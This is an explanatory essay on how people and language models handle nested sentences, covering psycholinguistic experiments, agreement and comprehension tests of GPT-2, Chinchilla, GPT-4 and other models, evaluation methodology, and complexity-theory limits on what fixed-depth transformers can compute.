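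Frequency also drops steeply with depth in structures that put little strain on memory. *Multiple final embedding of clauses* (2010) counts clauses added at the end of a sentence, as in "the cat that chased the dog that ran away", in English, Finnish, German and Swedish. Each further level, up to the fourth or fifth, is about seven times rarer than the one before, although the grammar sets no limit. So deep nesting may be rare partly because people seldom need that many clauses.

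### The missing verb

The linguist Janet Fodor noticed that English speakers can prefer a doubly nested sentence when one of its verbs is missing. "The patient who the nurse who the clinic had hired admitted met Jack" is grammatical. Removing "admitted" gives "The patient who the nurse who the clinic had hired met Jack", which is ungrammatical because "the nurse" no longer has a verb, yet many readers don't notice.

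In a questionnaire by Gibson and Thomas (1999), readers rated nested sentences with a missing verb no worse than the complete versions. Christiansen and MacDonald then showed sentences one word at a time and asked after each word whether the sentence was still grammatical. Their participants rated the incomplete version significantly better. The two versions were equally long, so a preference for shorter sentences can't explain the result. French speakers also rate the incomplete version higher.

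Gibson and Thomas explain the illusion by the cost of remembering what is still to come. At "the clinic", the reader is waiting for three verbs. Each relative clause also has a gap to fill, where its object would normally stand (the nurse admitted *whom*?). Waiting for the main verb is free. Every other expectation costs one unit for each new person or thing that the sentence has introduced since the expectation arose:

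- The outer relative clause's verb and gap cost 2 units each, for the nurse and the clinic.
- The inner relative clause's verb and gap cost 1 unit each, for the clinic.

The total is 6 units. If that exceeds the reader's capacity, the reader drops the expectation that takes up the most units, which is the one for the outer relative clause, at 4. "Admitted" is the verb of that clause, so the reader doesn't notice when it is missing and has trouble when it is present.

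Gibson's later theory places most of the difficulty at the verbs. A verb is harder to connect to its nouns when more new people, things or events come between them. A sentence with a missing verb is easier overall because it requires fewer connections. The theory explains less directly why the middle verb is the one that is left out, although removing it does reduce the difficulty most.

Vasishth, Suckow and colleagues (2010), in *Short-term forgetting in sentence comprehension*, tested both theories in English and German. They measured reading times because the theories concern what happens during reading, and most earlier evidence came from ratings. They used sentences like "The carpenter who the craftsman that the peasant carried hurt supervised the apprentice", with or without "hurt". In some experiments, participants pressed a key to reveal each word and hide the previous one. In others,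 a camera tracked their eyes. Both theories predict that people will slow down at the last verb, or just after it, when "hurt" is included.

| Experiment | Participants | Slower version | Correct answers: complete / verb missing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English, word by word | 49 | complete | 58% / 66% |
| English, extra words between the verbs | – | complete | 54% / 63% |
| English, eye tracking | 47 | complete | 55% / 70% |
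| German, word by word | 39 | verb missing | 65% / 72% |
| German, eye tracking | 51 | verb missing | 69% / 71% |
| English with commas, word by word | 50 | complete | 54% / 64% |
| English with commas and "who" throughout | 41 | complete | 55% / 61% |

In the first English experiment, readers spent about a third longer on the word after the last verb when the sentence was complete. German readers did the opposite, spending about 15% longer on the last verb and the word after it when a verb was missing. (For the last English experiment, the printed coefficients have the opposite sign from the others, but the text describes the usual English pattern.)

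The sentences introduce the same number of people in both languages, so if processing difficulty depended only on such counts, the illusion should be the same in both. Vasishth and colleagues suggest that German speakers are better at remembering that a verb is due because German puts the verb at the end of every subordinate clause. They conclude that experience can change or even reverse the effects of memory overload.

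German also requires commas around relative clauses, so readers might simply count them. Adding commas to the English sentences did not remove the illusion, but Vasishth and colleagues note that commas could still be part of the explanation, because German readers have had years of practice in using them. Case may also matter. In their German example, each relative pronoun, "den", is visibly an object and the nouns that follow are visibly subjects, while English "who" and "that" carry no such mark. German readers might do better because their sentences contain more information about who did what, which would help even someone with little practice. The comparison is therefore good evidence against a fixed limit that is the same in every language, but weaker evidence that practice makes the difference.

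### Interference and expectation

In another account, the difficulty lies in retrieving the right noun from memory. Lakretz, Hupkes and colleagues (2020), in *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans*, describe a version by Lewis and Vasishth. The reader stores parts of the sentence in memory, and each new word triggers a search for the part it belongs with. At a verb, the reader searches for a noun with matching features, such as being singular and a subject. The reader usually retrieves the noun with the most matches, but the process is noisy, so similar nouns are sometimes confused.

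This account predicts that readers will understand a sentence better if its nouns are less alike, even if its depth and length stay the same. It doesn't have to assume a limit on the number of clauses, because the reader does the same search at every level and the search becomes less reliable as memory fills up with competing nouns. In that respect the reader resembles the noisy bracket counter.

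A third account combines imperfect memory with expectations. Futrell and Levy proposed that readers predict the next word from a damaged record of the words before it, and fill in what is missing with whatever is common in their language. The difficulty of a word w is then

−log P(w | m),

averaged over the records m that the sentence might leave in memory. The less probable the word seems given what the reader remembers, the harder it is.

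An example with invented numbers shows how this could produce the difference between English and German. Suppose an English reader and a German reader with equally poor memories have each seen three nouns and two verbs. Neither can remember whether the sentence began with two nested relative clauses, which would require a third verb, or with something simpler that wouldn't. The fragments they remember are ten times as likely after a nested beginning as after a simpler one. If simpler beginnings are fifty times as common in English, the odds of a nested beginning are 10 to 50. A third verb then has a probability of one in six, so the English reader expects no more verbs, and seeing one carries about 2.6 bits of surprise. If simpler beginnings are only twice as common in German, the probability rises to five in six and the surprise falls to about 0.3 bits.

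Hahn, Futrell, Levy and Gibson (2022) developed this account by assuming that readers retain whatever helps prediction most. It implies that changing a single word can make a nested sentence easier to read. "The fact" is followed by a "that" clause more often than "the report" is, so a reader who has lost part of the sentence should find it easier to reconstruct the clause after "fact". Their reading experiments in English supported this prediction. Distance alone cannot explain the result, since both words are equally far from the verb, and confusion between similar nouns doesn't obviously explain it either.

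Vasishth and colleagues mention experiments by Jaeger and others that pose a further problem for the distance theories. Extra phrases between an English noun and its verb made people read the verb *faster*, apparently because they increasingly expected it. Studies of German and Hindi found similar effects. This supports a role for expectation, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that English readers are worse than German readers at holding on to an expected verb. Vasishth and colleagues don't resolve that conflict.

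### Agreement errors in Italian

Agreement errors give some evidence about which noun a reader has paired with which verb, while reading times show only where people slow down. In "The boys who the daughter near the women loves know the farmer", "loves" has to agree with "daughter" and "know" with "boys". If a reader accepts "love" in place of "loves", they may have connected the verb to one of the plural nouns.

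Lakretz and colleagues tested 61 Italian psychology students after finding that a language model failed on the inner verb of such nested sentences. Each student saw 540 sentences over two days, one word every half second, and had to spot errors. A third were correct, a third had a verb in the wrong number (singular or plural), and the rest were fillers, many with other kinds of errors. Each session began with 40 practice trials that used different words. Throughout the experiment, the screen showed "Bravo!" after a right answer and "Peccato..." ("Too bad...") after a wrong one.

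The students made few mistakes when one noun and verb were complete before the next pair began, as in "The son says that the boy loves". They missed more agreement errors in nested sentences, especially when the two subjects differed in number. This difference hurt their performance more at the inner verb than at the main verb, although the main verb is always further from its subject. If difficulty simply grew with distance, the main verb would have been affected more. Lakretz and colleagues note that the retrieval account of Lewis and Vasishth predicts more processing at the inner verb, but that nobody had yet used it to work out how many agreement errors to expect.

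On the hardest sentences, which had a phrase like "near the women" before the inner verb, the students did only slightly better than chance (p = 0.028). Even that comparison is uncertain, because someone who guesses will miss half the errors only if they answer "correct" half the time. Up to two thirds of the sentences contained an error, so some students may have leaned towards "incorrect" and so missed fewer errors without understanding the sentences any better.

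Lampinen's *Can Language Models Handle Recursively Nested Grammatical Structures?* reanalysed the data from the 55 students who finished, using only each student's first encounter after practice with each type of error at the inner verb. The students missed 11% of errors when all three nouns were plural and 15% when all three were singular. When the main subject was plural and the inner subject singular, they missed 54% if the third noun was plural and 62% if it was singular. So even after 40 practice trials, they were not clearly better than chance when they first met the hardest sentences.

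All these sentences have the same length and depth, so a limit on depth alone can't explain why errors range from 11% to 62%. Interference from the main subject explains this range fairly well. The low error rates don't show that students understood the structure, though, because when all three nouns are plural, a student who connects the verb to the wrong noun still gives the right answer.

These sentences also contain only one nested clause. Hardly anyone doubts that Italian speakers have a rule for one relative clause inside a sentence, yet they missed some types of error more than half the time. A high error rate at a given depth is therefore poor evidence that someone lacks the rule for that depth.

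Performance on the hardest type may have improved with repetition, but each student saw it only five times and the trend was not quite significant (p = 0.063). If real, the trend would reduce an error rate of 54% to about 32% by the fifth encounter. Students could have been learning how to handle the sentence, or just to watch the inner verb. Lampinen points out that the students had far more training than language experiments usually provide, which makes the results a poor measure of what people can do unprepared.

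### Overload or a learned limit

How steeply people's comprehension declines as nesting deepens is weak evidence of whether they have a general procedure or a learned, limited skill. The decline is sharp. Hardt's *Sparks of Pure Competence in LLMs* cites a study by Thomas in which sentences with one nested clause were easy and those with two were nearly incomprehensible. A general procedure with limited capacity could produce this drop. Gibson and Thomas assign processing loads of 2, 6 and 12 units to sentences with one, two and three nested clauses of this kind, so a reader who can manage 5 units would succeed at depth one and fail at depth two. A learned skill could decline gradually, because people meet each further level less often.

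Doubly nested sentences with easier wording are more informative. *Center embedding* quotes an example by De Roeck and colleagues that most readers can follow, "example-sentences that people that you know produce are more likely to be accepted". The innermost subject, "you", doesn't introduce a new person into the conversation, so Gibson and Thomas's method gives the sentence a score of 2, the same as for ordinary single nesting. People can also understand, with some effort, sentences such as "The fact that the employee who the manager hired stole supplies worried the executive". These examples rule out a fixed limit of one nested clause. They fit a general procedure that becomes overloaded well, but people might instead have learned these particular patterns, since phrases like "people that you know" are common.

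More time should help if people have the right procedure but too little memory. The evidence is thin and rather mixed. In the English eye-tracking experiment, the sentence stayed on the screen until the reader pressed a key, yet readers answered only 55% of questions about complete sentences correctly, where guessing would give 50%. They did no better than when each word disappeared. However, Vasishth and colleagues designed the questions only to check that people were paying attention, and gave no feedback, so participants had little reason to work the sentence out. Ratings give slight evidence that more time helps. Hardt notes that Gibson and Thomas's participants could reread the sentences, although they were told to read them once, while Christiansen's could not. Only Christiansen's participants preferred the version with the missing verb. Rereading may have weakened the illusion, but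 the studies differed in other ways, and even Gibson and Thomas's participants did not prefer the grammatical version.

German readers' success is evidence against a universal limit at two levels of nesting. It could reflect either a general procedure that is easier to run in German or a learned skill that German speakers practise more. Lakretz and colleagues suggest that people might be able to track two long-distance noun-verb pairs at once but fail on three. They expect a fully recursive mechanism to handle each new level of nesting the same way as the last, and sentences with one or two nested clauses can't properly test this.

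A fairer test would add a level of nesting while keeping memory load constant. "The book that the editor that people that you know admire praised sold well" has three nested clauses, but by Gibson and Thomas's count its memory load is 6 units, the same as that of the sentence about the patient and the nurse. If memory load were the only obstacle, readers should find the two sentences about equally hard.

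## Tests of language models on nested sentences

A language model gives every possible next token a probability, so researchers can test it on subject-verb agreement without asking it a question. They give it the start of a sentence, such as "The keys that the man near the cabinet", and check whether it gives "holds" a higher probability than "hold". A model that guessed at random would be wrong about half the time.

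*Can Transformers Process Recursive Nested Constructions, Like Humans?* (Lakretz, Desbordes and colleagues, 2022) reports this test on eight transformers, including four sizes of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019. In short sentences like "The keys that the man holds are", the GPT-2 models made almost no errors on the inner verb, "holds". But when a phrase like "near the cabinet" was added after "man", every GPT-2 model got the inner verb wrong more than half the time if the inner subject was singular and the other two nouns were plural. All four still did better than chance on the outer verb, "are", which is further from its subject.

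A model that had simply lost track of the man would be wrong about half the time. A higher error rate suggests that other nouns were deciding the answer. "Agree with the nearest noun" is one rule that would fail on every sentence of this pattern, and it would also explain the near-perfect scores on short sentences, where the nearest noun is the right one. It can't be the whole explanation, because the GPT-2 models stayed above chance on the reverse pattern, with a plural inner subject between two singular nouns. (Two models called RoBERTa, which read the words on both sides of a gap, failed on both patterns.)

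### What a short prompt changed

These scores are now out of date, and even at the time the comparison with people was uneven. The Italian students had practice trials and feedback, whereas the models had neither. Lampinen therefore tested Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model from DeepMind, with and without a few correct sentences placed before each test item. The shortest prompts had two sentences, such as "The computer that the children build is fancy". The longer ones had eight, only one or two of which had extra words between the inner subject and its verb. No prompt contained the hardest pattern, or any noun or verb from the test.

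The table gives Chinchilla's error rates on the inner verb, from 512 sentences of each pattern. The last column is for sentences with one more clause around them, such as "The people whom the actors that the boy behind the daughters interrupts". The outermost noun in these sentences was always plural.

| Outer subject, inner subject, nearest noun | No prompt | Two sentences | Eight sentences | Eight sentences, one level deeper |
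| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| singular, singular, singular | 25% | 4% | 4% | 5% |
| plural, singular, singular | 41% | 6% | 6% | 8% |
| singular, singular, plural | 72% | 8% | 8% | 8% |
| plural, singular, plural | 92% | 19% | 16% | 39% |
| singular, plural, singular | 15% | 12% | 4% | 9% |
| plural, plural, singular | 9% | 0% | 1% | 2% |
| singular, plural, plural | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| plural, plural, plural | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

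Without a prompt, all three nouns seemed to influence Chinchilla's choice of verb. When all three were singular, it wrongly preferred the plural verb on 25% of sentences. With the inner subject still singular, a plural outer subject raised this to 41%, a plural nearest noun to 72%, and both together to 92%. The inner subject, which the verb should agree with, still had the most influence. When the other two nouns were singular, making it plural raised the share of plural verbs from 25% to 85%. A small set of heuristics would produce figures like these if each noun added weight to the verb form that matched it and the model also favored plural verbs overall.

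Adding two short sentences to the prompt removed most of Chinchilla's errors, and it then did better than the students on every pattern. A model a tenth of its size also did better than the students on every pattern, with an error rate of 25% on the hardest one. The comparison is rough, since the students had to spot errors in Italian and could wait for the end of the sentence, while the models chose the next word in English.

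The extra level of nesting raised the error rate on the hardest pattern from 16% to 39% but barely changed it on the others. The large increase came where the extra level added a third plural noun to a sentence with a singular subject. This looks more like interference from the plural nouns than like a rule that stops working at some depth, since a depth limit should have raised errors on every pattern. Distance mattered less. Adding two more plural phrases just before the verb raised the error rate only from 16% to 20%.

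Chinchilla did not need to see nested clauses in the prompt to handle them. When Lampinen gave it a prompt of eight sentences without any, its error rate on the hardest pattern was still well below the students'. Plain instructions to complete the sentences with correct grammar hardly helped. The examples did more than indicate that the text should be grammatical, because one prompt with mostly singular outer subjects and plural inner ones made Chinchilla noticeably worse on the opposite arrangement.

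With eight sentences in the prompt, the average error rate on the outer verb across the eight patterns fell from 27% to 8%, but on the pattern plural, singular, plural it rose from 4% to 21%. Without a prompt, the model's bias toward plural verbs had led it to the right answers on that pattern, and the prompt worked partly by weakening that bias.

Lampinen suggests that a model without a prompt may be imitating careless writing. A search of Chinchilla's web training text found 181 roughly similar sentences. Of the 43 nested ones that Lampinen read, at least 7 contained grammatical errors. This seems too few to explain the failures. The test counts an error only when the model gives the wrong verb a higher probability than the right one, so a model that reproduced errors at that rate, about one sentence in six, would still pass every item. Imitation could explain an error rate of 92% only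 if writers got this particular pattern wrong more often than right.

### Up to four levels of nesting

Agreement tests check one verb at a time. A question about who did what to whom is closer to a test of understanding. Hardt gave four models sentences with one to four nested clauses, like "The teacher the student the driver saw hit is happy", and asked "Who saw who?" or "Who hit who?" Each score comes from 200 sentences. GPT-4's accuracy depended heavily on how many worked examples the prompt contained:

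| Verb in the question | Examples | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Innermost | 0 | 100% | 50% | 38.5% | 19.5% |
| Innermost | 5 | 100% | 100% | 90% | 84.5% |
| Next one out | 0 | – | 16.5% | 1.5% | 0% |
| Next one out | 5 | – | 90.5% | 98% | 41% |
| Next one out | 20 | – | 100% | 100% | 43.5% |
| Next one out | 25 | – | 99.5% | 100% | 84% |
| Next one out | 30 | – | 99.5% | 100% | 69% |

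In an informal survey, nine people answered similar questions with 89% accuracy at level one, 61% at level two and 53% at level three. When the prompt contained examples, GPT-3.5 and two Llama 3 models did much worse than GPT-4 on the deeper sentences. Without examples, the larger Llama model beat GPT-4 on the innermost verb at levels two to four. Hardt calls the evidence far from conclusive, but reads GPT-4's results as a sign that it may have acquired the unbounded grammar that Chomsky attributes to people, with much looser limits on performance than people have. On this reading, the examples clarify the task, and the scores then reflect an ability the model already had.

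A model can answer questions about the innermost verb while ignoring the rest of the sentence, because that verb's subject and object are always the last two nouns before the first verb, at any depth. Hardt asked about the next verb out partly to avoid this problem. Another test made some noun phrases longer, so that counting back a fixed number of words would fail. With 15 examples, GPT-4 still scored 95%, 100% and 63.5% at levels two, three and four. But a model could still find the answer by counting nouns, because the answer to "Who hit who?" always consists of the second-last and third-last nouns.

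The examples in a prompt also came from the same level as the question, so a model could copy an answer pattern that works at level four without having a rule for getting from level three to level four. It would be a much better test of a general procedure to show a model examples from levels one and two and then question it about levels three and four.

GPT-4's mistakes also suggest that examples do more than clarify the task. Hardt examined 30 errors that GPT-4 made on the innermost verb without examples, ten at each of levels two, three and four. All 30 answers had the right form, and 28 had the right subject but the wrong object. Even without examples, GPT-4 was apparently attempting the right task, which was to name who saw whom. At level four, its accuracy on the next verb out fell from 84% to 69% when the number of examples in the prompt rose from 25 to 30, a larger drop than chance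 would normally produce with 200 sentences. The five extra examples are unlikely to have made the task less clear.

Hardt also tested the missing-verb illusion by asking GPT-4 whether sentences were grammatical. Half of them lacked a verb. Given zero or five examples, GPT-4 scored within a few points of chance. Given ten, it scored 83.5% at level two, 66.5% at level three and 59% at level four, which Hardt considers notably better than human performance.

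Removing a verb also makes a sentence one word shorter. The complete sentences ended in "is happy", "is glad" or "left", so they had only two lengths at each level. If the three endings were equally common, a rule that accepted only the longest sentences would be right five times in six, or 83% of the time. GPT-4 may not have used length, but its score at level two is no evidence that it detected which noun was missing its verb.

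### Plausible and implausible twins

A reader who knows about cats and dogs can answer most questions about "The cat that the dog chased meowed" without working out its structure. Researchers can detect this by asking about a second sentence with the same structure, for which general knowledge suggests the wrong answer.

*The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model* (Madhusudan, Chen and Emami, 2025) introduces CenterBench, a test with 9,720 questions about 360 sentences, each with one to six nested clauses. Half the sentences are plausible and half are implausible. In the implausible ones, each noun is paired with a verb that suits a different noun, so that a waiter delivers mail, for example. Each noun in a sentence has two easy questions (what it did, and who acted on it or what it acted on), two medium ones, and two hard ones about causes and consequences.

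They tested three models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3, and a reasoning version of each, which writes out its thinking before it answers. Without reasoning, accuracy fell from about 80% at level one to between 24% and 52% at level six. Plausible and implausible sentences were about equally hard at the first two levels. From level three, the models did better on plausible ones, and the difference reached more than 9 points at level six. Claude's scores on the easy questions show a much larger gap:

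| Level | No reasoning: plausible / implausible | Gap (points) | Reasoning: plausible / implausible | Gap (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 99% / 95% | 4 | 100% / 99% | 1 |
| 2 | 88% / 82% | 7 | 100% / 93% | 6 |
| 3 | 84% / 67% | 17 | 98% / 93% | 5 |
| 4 | 87% / 53% | 34 | 97% / 93% | 4 |
| 5 | 84% / 51% | 33 | 100% / 93% | 6 |
| 6 | 81% / 43% | 38 | 95% / 92% | 3 |

To see why a widening gap matters, suppose that a model works out the structure with probability p, and otherwise gives the most plausible answer. That answer is right with probability a on plausible sentences and b on implausible ones. The model's accuracy is then p + (1 − p)a on the first kind and p + (1 − p)b on the second, so the gap is

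(1 − p)(a − b).

A model that nearly always finds a sentence's structure has almost no gap in accuracy between plausible and implausible sentences, however good its guesses about the world are. The gap grows as p, the share of questions for which the model finds the structure, falls with depth. A model that used plausibility alone would already have a large gap at level one. In this simple picture, Claude without reasoning found the structure for at most 43% of the easy questions at level six, because its accuracy on implausible sentences can't be lower than p.

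The widening gap therefore suggests that models use a statistical shortcut when parsing fails, but it doesn't show why parsing fails. A general procedure that runs short of memory would produce the same curve as a rule that stops at level three, if the model made plausible guesses after either one failed.

Plausible sentences gave the models little or no advantage on some types of question. On questions like "What did the entity that was startled do?", plausibility made a difference of only 1.8 points. On questions about the consequences of a noun's involvement, the models did slightly better with implausible sentences, scoring 20% compared with 15% for plausible ones. Madhusudan and colleagues think that familiar associations led the models to wrong answers on these questions.

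The twins also differ in their nouns and verbs, not only in plausibility. One implausible sentence ends "sprayed at trumpeted at echolocated roared", and it takes some effort to see where one verb stops and the next begins. Deeper sentences contain more of these verbs, so this difficulty also grows with depth and could account for part of the widening. Madhusudan and colleagues reply that unfamiliar combinations of words are part of what makes a sentence implausible. That is a reasonable reply about unfamiliar combinations, but less so about the difficulty of reading stacked prepositions.

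A closer match would use the same words in a different order. Reversing the order of the nouns in "The mouse that the cat that the dog chased caught squeaked" gives the implausible "The dog that the cat that the mouse chased caught squeaked". Because the words and structure are the same, any difference in accuracy must come from who does what to whom. This method also works for deeper nesting if the writer chooses the chain of nouns carefully.

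People's results followed no clear pattern. They did equally well on both kinds of sentence at level one, better on plausible sentences at levels two and four, and better on implausible ones at level three. Their accuracy on plausible sentences was 83%, 67%, 39% and 72% at levels one to four. Madhusudan and colleagues suggest that people may pay closer attention to grammar when meaning doesn't help. But this was a pilot with 24 volunteers, and each percentage comes from three people answering six questions about a single sentence. A score based on 18 answers has a standard error of around 10 percentage points even if the answers are independent, and one unusually easy sentence could explain the rise in accuracy at level four. The human data are too limited to establish a contrast with the models.

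### Failures that come from the test

One reasoning trace in CenterBench suggests that a model may fail without misreading a sentence's structure. Gemini refused to say who read the mailman his rights. The stated reason was that nobody in the sentence did so directly, but the chain of clauses pointed to the teacher. The trace doesn't make clear whether Gemini lost track of the chain or followed it and rejected an odd result. Only losing track of the chain would be a parsing failure.

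Millière and Rathkopf (2026) argue in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation* that researchers often overlook obstacles that can hide a model's competence. Psychologists ask whether nerves or unclear instructions were to blame when a person fails a test, but people tend to conclude that a model that fails lacks the ability. Millière and Rathkopf define competence as a system's computational capacity to meet the standard of a task under fair conditions, and they describe three kinds of obstacle. The test may require some other skill, the model may get too little computation, or one process inside the model may override another that has the right answer.

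For Millière and Rathkopf, a difficulty counts as an excuse for failure only if it actually lowers performance and is conceptually separate from the ability under test. Hardt's scoring is a likely example. It accepted only answers that matched the expected wording exactly, and the smaller Llama model scored 0.5% on sentences with a single nested clause. The model probably failed to produce the required wording, which is separate from knowing who saw whom.

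The best evidence that the form of a question matters comes from *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (Hu and Levy, 2023), which tested three models from Google's Flan-T5 family and three from OpenAI's GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 series. To check whether a model distinguishes "Every child has studied" from "Every child have studied", a researcher can compare the probabilities it gives to the two sentences, or show it both and ask which is better English. Asking also requires the model to report a judgement about language. Across tasks on grammar, plausibility and word prediction, comparing probabilities nearly always worked at least as well as asking, and the two methods agreed less as the questions moved further from plain word prediction.

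Hu and Levy propose that if models have any competence, it is natural to look for it in the probabilities they assign to strings, and to treat their answers to prompts as performance. On this view, a model that answers a question about grammar wrongly may still know the grammar, which weakens Katzir's illustration, in which GPT-3.5 was asked to comment on a nested sentence.

Lakretz and colleagues compared probabilities directly, as Hu and Levy recommend, so GPT-2's errors can't be attributed to being asked questions. By the same standard, Chinchilla also lacked competence on the hardest pattern, since it preferred the wrong verb on 92% of sentences in isolation. Lampinen credits it with the ability because two sentences of context changed the probabilities. Reconciling these conclusions requires an explanation of which context reveals what a model knows. Testing sentences in isolation isn't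 inherently better, since a model's probabilities always depend on what comes before, but the choice of context needs a justification other than that it produces the best score.

### How to test an excuse

A defender of a model can use this reasoning to excuse any failure, since some untried prompt might still work. Linguists face the same problem when they attribute a speaker's errors to performance. Lampinen's rule that people and models should face comparable tests prevents unfair comparisons, but it doesn't establish what either knows, because both could fail a fair test for irrelevant reasons or pass it by a shortcut.

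Researchers can test an excuse for a model's failure when the excuse is a specific obstacle they can measure separately. Millière and Rathkopf describe a dispute about letter puzzles in which a model sees ABC turn into ABE and has to change another string in the same way. Models did well with the normal alphabet and worse with a shuffled one. Critics concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Defenders replied that the shuffled version requires counting positions, which models do badly. If the defenders are right, a model that can count positions in the shuffled alphabet should solve the puzzles. If it counts correctly and still fails, poor counting doesn't explain the failure.

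One explanation for Chinchilla's errors was that it didn't know it should write correct English. Yet without a prompt, it made few or no errors on several patterns in the same test. Lampinen anticipates this objection and answers that uncertainty about the task could do more harm on hard sentences, where a general preference for plural verbs can affect the answer more. This may be true, but it makes the explanation compatible with both success and failure, so the explanation needs independent evidence.

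To test whether a prompt reveals an ability or teaches it, researchers could give the same prompt to a model that can't already have the ability. For example, they could train one model on ordinary text and another on text without nested clauses. If a short prompt makes only the first model succeed, it probably reveals something that model had already learned, but if both succeed, the prompt is supplying the method. Researchers could also test sentences nested more deeply than those in the prompt and, where they control the training, more deeply than those in the training data. Testing at greater depths is demanding. In their earlier study, Lakretz and colleagues report that recurrent networks trained on artificial sentences nested up to five deep failed on deeper ones.

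Evidence from inside a model can show more than its outputs do, because it doesn't depend on finding the right prompt. The same study examined 20 recurrent networks trained on Italian text. In each, a handful of the 1,300 units carried the grammatical number of a distant subject forward to its verb. Disabling the two most important units reduced the networks' accuracy to chance, on average, when a singular noun stood between a plural subject and its verb.

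In one network, the most important unit stored the outer subject's grammatical number throughout a nested clause, so it could not also store the inner subject's. Lakretz and colleagues predicted that the networks would handle two long-distance subject-verb pairs in succession but fail on the inner verb when one pair was nested in the other, and tests confirmed this. The failure had an identified cause, a store with room for about one item, and could not reasonably be blamed on the instructions.

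To defend a transformer in the same way, a researcher would have to find a value that still marks "the boy" as the singular subject in the sentences where the model prefers "interrupt". They would then have to show that suppressing the influence of the other nouns lets that value determine the verb.

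## What a fixed number of layers can compute

Before searching a transformer for a procedure, a researcher needs to know which procedures can run in one forward pass. Complexity theory, the study of how much time, memory or circuitry a problem requires, has fairly precise results about what a fixed number of layers can compute. For some tasks, these results rule out the strongest reading of "the network learned the algorithm", however the network was trained.

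### Simulating an automaton

A *finite automaton* has a finite set of states, a finite set of input symbols, and a rule δ that gives the next state from the current state and the next symbol:

q_t = δ(q_{t−1}, σ_t),

where σ_t is the symbol at position t and q_t is the state after it. The four-state bracket checker works this way. So does a parity checker, which has two states, "even" and "odd", and changes state at every 1. A network *simulates* an automaton at length T if it gives the right state after every symbol of every string of that length.

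A recurrent network can apply δ once per symbol. A transformer that copied this method would need T layers for T symbols. *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (2026) explains that a transformer can use fewer layers only if several updates can be combined into a single step.

The computational shortcuts that Liu and colleagues studied combine updates. They define a shortcut as a series of networks, one for each input length T, in which the number of layers grows more slowly than T. They also want the width (roughly, the number of units at each position) to grow no faster than a power of T. Without that limit, a shallow network could store every answer, which would take about 10^30 entries for strings of 100 bits.

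The definition lets the weights change with the input length. An automaton therefore has a shortcut if each length has a network that works, even if no single network works for every length.

### Eight shuffles in three rounds

Liu and colleagues first prove that every finite automaton has a shortcut with about log₂ T layers. The shortcut combines changes of state instead of following the state itself.

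Suppose three cups stand in the order ABC. Move X swaps the left two cups and move Y swaps the right two. Applying the moves X Y X X Y Y X Y one at a time takes eight steps and gives BAC, BCA, CBA, BCA, BAC, BCA, CBA and finally CAB.

Pairing takes three rounds:

| Round | What each block of moves amounts to |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | XY: left cup goes to the right end; XX: nothing; YY: nothing; XY: left cup goes to the right end |
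| 2 | left cup goes to the right end; left cup goes to the right end |
| 3 | left cup goes to the right end, twice |

Doing that to ABC gives BCA and then CAB, as before. The four pairs in round 1 don't depend on one another, so one layer can compute them all at once.

After one round, each block covers two moves. Each later round joins neighbouring blocks in pairs, doubling the number of moves a block covers, so after L rounds each block covers 2^L moves. A string of 100 moves needs seven rounds and a string of 1,000 needs ten.

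The method works because steps applied in a fixed order give the same result however they are grouped. This holds for every automaton, since each symbol acts as a small table from old states to new ones. Combining two tables gives another of the same size. In the bracket checker without its rejection rule, "(" is the table 0→1, 1→2, 2→3, 3→3, so "((" is the table 0→2, 1→3, 2→3, 3→3.

In the transformer version, layer l has one attention head that fetches the table from 2^(l−1) positions back and another that keeps the position's own table, and the MLP combines the two. Every position ends up with the table for the whole string so far, so the network gives all the intermediate states too. Computer scientists call this an *associative scan*. (Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, found that trained language models use something close to it, sometimes after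 working out a parity first.)

### When the number of layers can stay constant

A network tracking three cups doesn't need more layers as the string of moves grows. Every rearrangement of three cups is a rotation of the row by zero, one or two places, sometimes followed by a swap of the left two. A rotation that comes after an odd number of these swaps counts in the opposite direction. So the network can first find, at every position, whether the number of swaps so far is odd. It can then add up the rotations, with a minus sign for those that count in the opposite direction, and take the remainder after dividing by 3.

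A 1965 theorem by Krohn and Rhodes generalises this by breaking any finite automaton into elementary parts, somewhat as a whole number breaks into primes. The parts are counters that wrap around, memory cells that hold the last value written to them and, in some automata, sets of permutations that don't break down any further. An automaton without parts of this last kind is *solvable*. In their second theorem, Liu and colleagues prove that a transformer can simulate any solvable automaton with a number of layers that depends on the number of states but not on T. In their construction, though, the width can grow doubly exponentially with the number of states.

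Their third theorem shows that a two-layer network can track a position on a line where moves past either end have no effect. One layer adds up all the moves so far. The other finds the last time the position was at an end of the line, so the network only has to add up the moves since then.

Five cups are different. The 60 rearrangements that an even number of swaps can produce form a set that doesn't break down, so an automaton that tracks five cups is not solvable. Liu and colleagues' fourth theorem states that no fixed number of layers can simulate such an automaton at every length, unless two complexity classes called TC⁰ and NC¹ are the same. (The theorem assumes that width grows at most as a power of T and numerical precision at most as log T.)

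TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits of a fixed depth can solve when their gates include ones that take a majority vote over any number of inputs. Fixed-depth transformers with limited precision can solve only problems in TC⁰. NC¹ contains the problems that circuits of simple two-input gates can solve if their depth may grow with the logarithm of the input length. David Barrington showed in the 1980s that finding the order of five objects after a sequence of shuffles is as hard as any problem in NC¹. If such a transformer could do this for sequences of any length, every problem in NC¹ would also be in TC⁰, which most complexity theorists think is impossible.

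Nobody seems to have proved that TC⁰ ≠ NC¹ yet. *Recurrent Looped Transformer* (2026) and *The Lagrangian Brain* (2026), from October and November, both still include it as a condition. That may change soon. In late November, Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, discussed OpenAI's and Anthropic's proofs that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of P ≠ NP. That result doesn't decide whether TC⁰ equals NC¹, but it also separates complexity classes that people had tried to separate for decades.

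If the classes differ, training cannot produce an ordinary transformer that tracks five cups in a single forward pass for strings of every length. The theorem does not establish the length at which a given network starts to fail.

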